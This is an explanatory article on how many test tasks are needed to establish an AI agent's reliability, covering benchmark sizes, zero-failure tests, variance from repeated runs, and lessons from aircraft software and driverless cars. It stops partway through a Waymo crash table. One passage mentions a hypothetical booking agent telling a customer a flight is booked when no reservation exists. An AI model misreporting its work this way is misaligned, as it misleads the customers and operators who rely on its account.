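# How many tasks an AI agent must be tested on before its reliability can be trusted

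## What a benchmark score says about an agent's reliability

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using a booking system. Researchers and companies test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking each result, and usually report the share of tasks the agent completed. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that people increasingly use these scores to decide whether to deploy agents, as well as to compare models. But deployment depends on reliability, which is how dependably the agent succeeds at the tasks it will meet in use. An agent that scores 90% on a benchmark may be reliable in one job and unreliable in another.

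*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test of agents that handle airline bookings. The agent gets 13 tools for reading and changing a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a policy document covering baggage, payment and cancellations. A second language model plays the customer. In one example, the customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

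That one item is a task, made up of a starting situation, a goal and a check. Changing reservations is a task type, a kind of work from which a tester can write many tasks. A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A score always applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold.

How a benchmark checks success matters as much as which tasks it sets. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may tell the customer the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. Comparing databases catches that failure but misses others. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who describe their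 public comparison of agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, read agents' logs and found that some had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. Checks can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Anthropic puts the contrast as two questions a developer can ask of the same task: "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" Two measures correspond to them:

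- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs at a task succeed.

Testers average both pass@k and pass^k over the tasks in a benchmark. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1, but they diverge quickly as k grows. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For a task with p = 0.9, at least one of eight runs is almost certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time.

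Nobody knows p in advance, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from recorded runs. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, three successes in four runs give an estimated pass^2 of 0.5, because three of the six possible pairs contain only successes.

The right measure depends on the job. A programmer who can test five candidate fixes and keep one that works cares about pass@5. An airline's agent gets one attempt at each customer's request, and other customers will bring the same request tomorrow, so the airline cares about consistency, which pass^k measures. Measured gaps between pass@1 and pass^k are often wide.

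Even pass^k doesn't quite measure the reliability the airline wants. Suppose two agents each score 90% on a benchmark of fifty tasks. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 45 tasks and always fails the other five.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | about 1.00 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Eight customers in a row, each with a task picked at random from the fifty, all served correctly | 0.43 | 0.43 |

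Agent B looks far better on pass^8, and in one respect it is, because the airline can learn which five requests it fails on and send those to staff. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises average accuracy for not distinguishing an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (The paper uses "reliability" more broadly, to include consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, well-judged confidence and limits on harm.) But if the airline doesn't redirect those requests, the two agents fail equally often across a run of different customers. Repeating each task measures the agent's behaviour on that task, while the failures an airline sees also depend on which tasks arrive.

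### The mix of tasks in use

Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the set of tasks a system meets in actual use, together with how often each occurs. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to work published in 1987 that was meant to make testing realistic enough for reliability measurements to reflect real use. A training slide by Musa (1999) shows part of a profile for a telephone service, in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls, 17% are unanswered voice calls, and 15% are fax calls.

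The overall failure rate is then the average of the failure rates on each task type, weighted by each type's share of the work. Suppose the booking agent fails on 2% of new bookings and 20% of refunds. At an airline where nine requests in ten are for new bookings and the rest are for refunds, it fails 3.8% of the time. After a storm, when half the requests are for refunds, the same agent fails 11% of the time.

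Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks come in the mix described by the operational profile. In their experiments GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Its average would be 87% if nine in ten questions came from the first set, but 59% if nine in ten came from the second. Their definition assumes that tasks are independent and that the model starts fresh each time, which is a fair approximation for separate booking conversations but a poor one for an agent that carries memory from one job to the next.

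A company that has deployed an agent can estimate its profile by sorting logged requests into classes and counting them. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this but gives each class's share as a range, because a short log leaves the share of rare requests uncertain. A company that hasn't deployed an agent has to guess or use records of how its staff spend their time.

Benchmark designers mostly do neither, because they have other aims. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that benchmarks built to be challenging are closer to fault-finding than to acceptance testing. Fault-finding favours hard and unusual cases in order to expose weaknesses that can be fixed, while acceptance testing samples the intended use to decide whether the system is good enough. Zhao uses an old study of nine IBM software products to show that a list of faults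 is a poor guide to reliability. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of them would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

A benchmark score is evidence about tasks that resemble the benchmark's, in roughly the same proportions. Yao and colleagues wrote the airline tasks themselves, using invented flights between 20 American cities and a simplified policy based on common sense. Success on these tasks is a good sign for a real airline, but using the score to estimate that airline's failure rate also requires an argument that its customers ask for similar things in similar proportions. Hardy and colleagues give the same warning about their own statistics, which can show that a result would hold on new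 benchmark-like tasks but not that the benchmark represents real-world use.

### Three meanings of "more testing"

An airline that needs more evidence can run each task more times, write more tasks of the same type, or test more types of work, each of which provides different information.

Running the same task several times shows whether a success was luck. In τ-bench, the customer's instructions and the starting database stay the same in every run, so the differences between runs come from randomness in the messages written by the two language models, one acting as the agent and the other as the customer. Eight runs of each of fifty tasks produce 400 conversations, but these cover only fifty situations. If the agent misreads a baggage rule that none of the tasks involve, more runs will not reveal the mistake.

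Zhao treats different phrasings of one request as variation within a task, and this variation can be large. In an experiment by Sclar and colleagues that Zhao cites, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older and much weaker model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The result doesn't show how often real users write in the formats that lower accuracy.

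Testing an agent on more tasks of one type shows how often it fails across the situations that type covers. Refunds, for example, depend on fare class, membership tier, payment method and the reason for cancelling, and an agent that handles each rule correctly on its own can still fail when two apply at once. A tester needs distinct tasks to cover those combinations and to estimate the failure rate for refunds in general. The number of tasks required rises steeply as the tolerable failure rate falls.

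Testing more types of task raises coverage, the share of relevant kinds of work that the tests represent. Results from ten thousand refund tasks are no evidence that an agent can rebook a family after a missed connection. *Princeton's AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard from Rabanser's group, reports that an agent's reliability profile depends heavily on the type of task, and that an agent that is dependable in open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service, or the reverse.

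An agent may therefore need thousands of tests for two separate reasons, and testing for one doesn't replace testing for the other. Showing a very low failure rate on refunds alone may take thousands of refund tasks. A company that wants to hand over hundreds of kinds of work may need thousands of tasks in total, even if it uses only a few dozen for each kind.

Hardy and colleagues study ranking reliability, which is how consistent an ordering of agents or models would remain if the tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks changed. A ranking can be very stable even if every agent in it fails too often to be useful.

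### How large benchmarks are

Agent benchmarks are small relative to those needs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard combines nine benchmarks, four of them subsets of larger ones, and Hardy and colleagues list the number of tasks in each.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Multi-step assistance on the web | 33 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing computational research papers | 45 |
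| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Resolving reported problems in software projects | 50 |
| τ-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 50 |
| SciCode | Implementing scientific algorithms | 65 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis and visualisation | 102 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | 165 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Navigating live websites | 300 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 |

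The median is 65 tasks, and all nine together have 1,117. The usable number can be smaller. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

The number of tasks is small for good reason. Yao and colleagues say they chose quality over quantity, because each task needs instructions precise enough to allow only one correct outcome. To write them, they ran an agent, read the conversation and revised the instructions, repeating this until no ambiguity remained. Later versions have grown mainly by adding kinds of work. The successor to τ-bench added 114 telecom tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). A further extension described in *CAST* (2026) has 218 tasks across four industries, of which 60 are for airlines, only ten more than in the original.

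A small test set works well for its usual purposes. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to see in a small sample. A small set is less useful for comparing agents that rarely fail. With one run per task, a fifty-task score moves in steps of two percentage points. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks will complete all fifty about 95% of the time, and one that fails once in a hundred will do so about 60% of the time. A perfect score therefore does little to distinguish the two agents, even though the second would fail ten times as many customers.

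Whether that difference matters depends on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a person who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. The same score could be good enough for a booking agent that drafts changes for staff to approve, but too low for one that issues refunds unsupervised.

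The evidence needed to trust an agent depends on how it will be used. Zhao gives an example of a claim precise enough to test, about a customer-support system that answers billing disputes. The claim specifies the customers, the software version, the unit (one conversation) and which failures count as serious. The company accepts the system only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Zhao's threshold is hypothetical, and an airline might choose 10% for drafts that staff will read or 0.1% for unsupervised refunds. The choice of threshold largely determines how many distinct tasks the test must contain.

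## What probability theory requires

Suppose the airline will let its agent issue refunds unsupervised only if the agent handles at least 99% of them correctly. The simplest check is a zero-failure test. The tester picks random refund tasks of the kind the airline receives, runs the agent once on each, and accepts the agent only if every run succeeds. Probability theory gives the number of tasks this test needs.

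### A test with no failures

If an agent succeeds on a randomly drawn task with probability R, and the draws are independent, it completes n tasks in a row with probability R^n. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of a perfect score on fifty tasks, completes 299 in a row only 5% of the time. By convention testers accept that 5% risk and call the result "95% confidence". The test is long enough when

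R^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R.

The table gives the smallest n for four standards, and the larger n required if the agent may fail one or two tasks and still pass.

| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 tasks | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

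Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the number of tasks required by ten. Zhao's hypothetical standard for billing disputes allows serious failures in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Showing that an agent meets this standard takes 119 conversations without a serious failure, which falls between the first two rows of the table.

The 95% means that an agent below the standard passes the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent meets the standard. To calculate that probability, the tester has to start with an assumption about how good agents tend to be. One method recommended in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. On that assumption, the 99% standard takes 298 tasks instead of 299, but a more pessimistic assumption would require more tasks.

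The same formula gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small failure rate f, the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. After n tasks with no failure, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. This upper limit would be about 6% after a perfect score on the fifty airline tasks in τ-bench, and about 11% after one on the 26 that Rabanser's group considered free of errors. For an agent that completed all 1,117 tasks in the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, it would be 0.27%, but only for work with the same mix of tasks.

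Allowing failures makes the test longer because more successes are needed to outweigh each failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control software trained by trial and error, gives figures for a looser standard of 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Meeting it takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 1,202 with fifty. Software that fails in 4.2% of the 1,202 trials still passes because so many trials leave little doubt about the true rate.

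Longer tests that allow some failures are also less likely to reject a good agent. An agent that fails once in a thousand tasks has a tenth of the failure rate that the 99% standard allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing a zero-failure test of 299 tasks. If the tester uses 473 tasks and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting this agent falls to 8%. With 628 tasks and two allowed failures, it falls to 3%. A zero-failure test needs the fewest tasks to accept an excellent agent, but it is a poor way to judge one that only just meets the standard.

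The tester has to choose the rule before starting. If the tester runs another 174 tasks whenever the first 299 produce exactly one failure, and then applies the one-failure rule, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Repairing the agent after a failure causes a larger problem, because the earlier successes belong to a different version. The repaired agent needs a new test on tasks that its developers didn't use to repair it.

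A 95% confidence level is not right for every decision either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns attempts to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, bases the number of tests on how serious a mistake would be. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, the paper calculates 915 tests for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%, about three times the zero-failure numbers in the table.

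### How many nines a job needs

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, that autonomous work in high-stakes settings requires "3-5 'nines'" of reliability, or 99.9% to 99.999%. A test that allows no failures would take 2,995 tasks to show 99.9% reliability and nearly 300,000 to show 99.999%.

They made this claim in response to the objection that accuracy could rise so high that it would no longer matter whether the remaining failures were predictable. They think that would happen at three to five nines, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there. They also expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard to achieve as the one before. Proving each cut, however, takes ten times as many tasks as proving the last.

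The post offers the range as a judgement, without deriving it, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible for some jobs. An airline that issues 1,000 refunds a day would make ten mistakes a day at 99%, one a day at 99.9%, and one every hundred days at 99.999%. Ten small overpayments a day may cost less than employing staff to prevent them, but deleting the booking database once every hundred days is far too often. The range therefore suits failures that are severe or hard to reverse, and an airline could set a strict limit for those and a looser one for everything else.

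Rabanser and colleagues allow a reliability "discount" for jobs in which someone checks the output, and they attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants that still make mistakes to human review. The size of the discount depends on what share of the mistakes the reviewer catches. If the airline wants no more than one refund in a thousand to go out wrong, and staff catch 95% of the agent's mistakes, the agent can fail on up to 2% of tasks. Showing that it meets this limit takes 149 tasks without a failure, compared with 2,995 if no one checks its work.

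The airline then also needs evidence about its staff. It could plant 59 faulty refunds among the drafts. If the reviewers caught them all, the airline could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of faults. (Confidence in both results together is at least 90%.) However, a short trial with many planted faults may overstate the catch rate, because in real use the reviewers would see only one faulty draft in fifty, week after week.

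Another approach lets the agent act alone on some tasks and sends the rest to experts. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for choosing which answers to release without review. An organisation sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, has experts grade the answers from a pilot, and picks the rule that releases the most answers within that limit. Only answers that the rule would release count as evidence. If a rule releases 40% of answers, a tester needs about 750 pilot tasks to obtain the 299 released answers that a 99% standard requires, and more if the tester compares several rules.

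Companies that use agents already rely on arrangements like these. The teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) named reliability as their main obstacle and dealt with it by limiting what agents may do. One team's agents investigate faults in running systems and write reports for engineers, but they can't change anything. Other teams give agents only to their own employees, who can spot mistakes at once. Seven teams had no existing test that covered their work, so they used expert review while they built their own test sets.

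An agent therefore needs three to five nines of reliability only in the minority of uses where its action is final and a mistake has serious consequences. These are also the uses where replacing human labour completely would save the most review time.

### Why repeated runs cannot replace new tasks

If 30 tasks run ten times each could stand in for 300 tasks, testers would avoid the skilled work of writing the other 270, since rerunning a task takes only computing time.

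Repeated runs of the same tasks can't replace runs of different tasks. If an agent always fails on the same 1% of refunds, it has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 different refunds that allows no failures. If the test instead uses 30 refunds and runs each one ten times, the agent's chance of passing rises to 74%. The nine repeat runs of each refund add no information, because the result depends only on whether any of the 30 belongs to the 1%.

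Repeated runs of a task support claims about that task. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes a method for building agents from written specifications, recommends running each high-risk test, such as one involving personal data, 50 times and releasing the agent only if it never fails. By the rule of three, 50 clean runs show a failure rate below about 6% in that situation. They don't show how the agent would handle a different request for the same data.

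Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for what each kind of testing contributes. Imagine M tasks drawn at random from the work in question, with N runs of each. Every task has its own success probability for this agent. The tester averages the runs for each task, then averages those results over all the tasks. The variance of the final score, a measure of how far it would move if someone repeated the whole exercise with new tasks, is

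variance of the score = (between-task variance) / M + (within-task variance) / (N × M).

Between-task variance measures how much the success probability differs from task to task. Within-task variance measures how much the result of a single run varies by chance. It equals p(1 − p) for a task with success probability p, averaged over the tasks. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the sum, but adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part, so the variance of the estimate never falls below the between-task variance divided by M, the number of tasks.

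In a simulated example, Milletarì and Kundu draw 20 tasks with success probabilities between 0 and 1 and run each 20 times. The average score is 48%, with a standard error of 0.073, giving a rough 95% range of 34% to 63%. A tester who mistook the 400 runs for 400 separate tasks would get a standard error of 0.025 and a range of 43% to 53%. With more runs of the same tasks, the mistaken standard error keeps shrinking towards zero, while the correct one stays about the same because the tester has still seen only 20 tasks.

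Miller (2024) had earlier calculated, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, how much repeated runs can help when success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance is 1/6. With one run on each of M tasks, the variance of the average score is (1/12 + 1/6)/M, or 1/(4M). Unlimited runs would remove the within-task variance and leave 1/(12M), so even they would improve precision no more than tripling the number of tasks. Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Two runs per task give the same precision as 1.5 times as many tasks run once each, four runs match twice as many, and six match 2.25 times as many. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, the 400 runs give the precision of about 55 tasks run once each.

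The factor of three applies only to that even spread. For any agent with an average success rate of s, the two variances add up to s(1 − s), so repeating runs on a fixed set of tasks can reduce the variance of the estimated success rate by at most a factor of s(1 − s) divided by the between-task variance. The two imaginary agents with 90% scores are opposite extremes. Agent A has the same success probability on every task, so its between-task variance is zero and another run gives the tester as much information as another task. Agent B always succeeds or always fails on a given task, so repeating a task adds no information. A tester can't know in advance which of them a new agent resembles, and needs many distinct tasks to find out.

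Real agents seem to fall in between. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. By the formula, repeating every task endlessly would make this agent's score about as precise as doubling the number of tasks would. For a stronger agent, which used Devstral-2 and scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, endless repetition would help only as much as adding about a third more tasks. These estimates are rough because ten runs give an imprecise standard deviation.

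Running the same tasks repeatedly is still useful for some questions. Across their configurations, Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a two-point gain in one run may be luck. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish measuring an agent's average on a fixed benchmark from estimating how it would do on the wider body of work. More runs can make the benchmark average as precise as anyone wants, but the wider estimate stays uncertain because the benchmark leaves out some tasks and may have the wrong mix of them.

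### Tasks that resemble each other

Distinct tasks can also fail to be independent. A tester who needs 300 refund tasks might write 12 situations and produce 25 versions of each by changing names, dates and fares. If the agent misreads the rule behind one situation, it will probably fail most of its 25 versions, so the test provides less information than 300 independent tasks would.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision:

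effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. The groups make no difference when ρ is 0, and each group counts as a single task when ρ is 1. For the 300 refund tasks, a modest ρ of 0.1 leaves an effective sample of 88, and a ρ of 0.9 leaves 13. A perfect score would then show that the failure rate is below roughly 3.4% in the first case and 20% in the second, compared with 1% if the tasks were independent.

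Measured values of ρ cover almost the whole range. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ averages 0.896 across 30 models. This correlation reduces the effective sample to about 130 questions and increases the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate the three leading models. On a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test is about as precise as one with a thousand independent questions.

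Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions by drawing many small tests from the same pool and measuring how much the scores varied. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Coding tasks from the same software project resemble each other much less than problems from the same template do, with a typical ρ of about 0.03. Even so, 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight projects eliminated this loss of precision.

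A tester can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because the estimate requires results that vary. Qiu estimates it from earlier agents' results instead. Results from ten earlier SWE-bench entries predicted the loss for a typical new entry to within 3% on most test designs, although individual entries differed widely. When there are no earlier results, it is safer to write one task per situation.

Test tasks can resemble one another without invalidating the zero-failure calculation. If the airline draws 300 requests at random from a year of logs, many will be alike, but they will appear as often as customers send them, and the calculation holds. It becomes unreliable when the tester picks a few situations and creates many versions of each. Even a random draw is a fair test of next year's reliability only if next year's requests come from the same mix. Safety engineers have argued for decades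 over when it is fair to treat tests as independent.

### Error bars near 100%

Error bars in benchmark reports usually come from the normal distribution, the bell curve. For a score s on n tasks, the 95% range is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). Miller recommends this method for general use. It works well for middling scores on large benchmarks but is inaccurate when a highly reliable agent is tested on a small one.

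When the score is 100%, s(1 − s) is zero and so is the error bar. Fifty successes in fifty tasks would seem to prove that the agent never fails. With 49 successes, the range runs from 94% to an impossible 102%. Bowyer and colleagues show both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. Bootstrapping, a common alternative in which a computer repeatedly resamples the observed results, also gives an error bar of zero after fifty successes in fifty tasks, because resampling them can produce only successes.

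Bowyer and colleagues also used simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions to measure how often the error bars contain the true success rate. At 100 questions, the nominally 95% error bars contained it 92.5% of the time, averaged over true success rates from 0 to 100%. They miss much more often when the true rate is near 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 99% gets a perfect score on 100 tasks 37% of the time, and each time the error bar has zero width and excludes the true rate.

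Better methods take one line of code. The Wilson interval adjusts the normal formula for small samples, and the Clopper–Pearson interval works directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. For fifty successes out of fifty, both give a range of about 93% to 100%. The rule of three gives a lower limit of 94% because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side, as does the zero-failure test, which is the Clopper–Pearson method applied to a perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson for ordinary use because Clopper–Pearson tends to give unnecessarily wide ranges, although the extra caution can be useful when deciding whether to let an agent act alone.

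The two-part variance formula has the same weakness. If an agent succeeds in every run of every task, both estimated variances are zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out, for a single task, that an estimated error of zero doesn't mean the true success rate is 100%. The zero-failure calculation is the appropriate one for a perfect record, with n set to the number of tasks.

### A hundred types of work

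Demanding a low failure rate can require thousands of test tasks for a single type of work. An airline that wants to hand over 100 types of work also needs a large number of test tasks, even at the moderate standard of 99% reliability, because there are so many types to test.

The airline may want to know only that the agent succeeds on 99% of requests overall. In that case, 299 tasks drawn at random from the whole mix are enough, however many types of work it contains. But an agent can pass this test and still fail every request of a rare type. If that type makes up 0.2% of the work and the agent never fails otherwise, it passes 55% of the time. The airline will want separate evidence about a type such as rebooking children who travel alone.

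Testing each of 100 types separately takes 299 tasks per type, or 29,900 in total. Raising the standard to 99.9% raises the total to 299,500. With either total, if all 100 types fell just short of the standard, about five would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident that no substandard type passes, the tester would need 757 tasks per type at the lower standard, or 75,700 in total.

With 299 tasks per type and no failures allowed, the test would also wrongly reject an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on every type for about 26 of the 100 types. Allowing one failure in 473 tasks per type would reduce the wrongful rejections to about eight but raise the total to 47,300 tasks.

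The multiplication assumes that success on one type of work is no evidence about another. If the agent's failure rate were known to be the same for every type, 299 tasks would be enough for all hundred. Benchmark records can help show how far evidence carries over, and one result suggests that failure rates can differ a good deal between types. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on 33 types of office-software task, using ten versions of each that changed the records and values but kept the operation the same. An agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked by typing commands succeeded on 78.7% of tasks. If its failure rate had been the same for every type, it would have been expected to complete all ten versions for about 9% of the types. It completed all ten for 40.6%, so its failures were concentrated in fewer types than an equal failure rate would predict.

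Ten successes out of ten are also weak evidence about any one type, since they show only that the failure rate is below 26%. To show 99% reliability separately for each of the 33 types, a tester would need 9,867 tasks, while the benchmark has 330.

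## What aircraft software and self-driving cars showed

Engineers faced the same statistical problem decades before anyone tested an AI agent, and under much stricter standards. Software that controls an aircraft may have to run for ten hours with no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can show that a program meets such a standard.

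### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that testers would have to run a program that just meets the aircraft standard for ten billion hours, on average, to see it fail once.

| Copies under test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. By the zero-failure formula, testing would have to last three times as long as the table lists, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that the program meets the standard.

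Extrapolating from repairs does not make it practical to test software to the aircraft standard. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rate as it falls with each fault removed. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the curve held down to the aircraft standard, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) shows the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

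### Why backup versions don't solve the problem

Aircraft designers guard against broken hardware by installing several copies of a component. The equivalent for software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let a majority vote decide each output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million, a rate testers can check. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system has roughly a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour.

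That figure holds only if the versions fail independently. If they don't, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be as high as about 1%. Testing for independence brings back the original problem, because testers have to measure how often versions fail together. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, testers will probably see none in 100 years. Where failures are common enough to study, the evidence is against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood says this happens because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone.

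An airline that has a second model check every refund faces the same difficulty. If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the checker misses 1% of those errors, one refund in 10,000 goes out wrong. But the checker may miss a larger share if it struggles with the same refunds as the agent. To show the one-in-10,000 rate directly, the airline would have to test the pair together on 29,956 refunds without a failure, as many as it would need for a single agent.

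A backup is easier to justify when it is much simpler than the main system. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a protection system that runs on about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired system as its backup. Engineers may be able to prove that something so simple never fails. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is flawed, Littlewood puts the combined failure probability at one in a million. This holds even if a flawed backup fails every time the main system does. It assumes that the backup is no more likely to be flawed on the occasions when the main system fails, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. The airline's equivalent would be a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund larger than the fare paid, though they would stop only that mistake.

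### What testing can support

Testing can demonstrate more modest levels of reliability. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on Sizewell B's software, but only after the plant had its licence. The tests available before then didn't represent the demands the system would meet. Experts who weighed all the evidence accepted a failure rate of one in 1,000 instead of the one in 10,000 originally required, and a review of the plant's wider safety case found that this was enough.

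Littlewood and Strigini derived a rule of thumb in 1993 for an assessor with no strong prior opinion. A system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. An agent that has handled 1,000 refunds correctly therefore has about a 50% chance of handling the next 1,000 without an error. By the same reasoning, it would need to handle about 19,000 without an error to have a 95% chance of getting through the next 1,000.

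### How far a driverless car has to drive

The natural standard for self-driving cars is the human driver, but human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The mileage needed to test the death rate is lowest if no deaths occur (a zero-failure test). According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, driving 275 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

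Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a gap only just larger than chance could explain. If the cars really were 20% safer, the test would have roughly an even chance of showing it. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. RAND testimony gives a 2015 rate of 78 injuries per 100 million miles, so a zero-failure test would take just under 4 million miles.

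### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, has published results for 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of crashes by human drivers on similar roads in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages it reports.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
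|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

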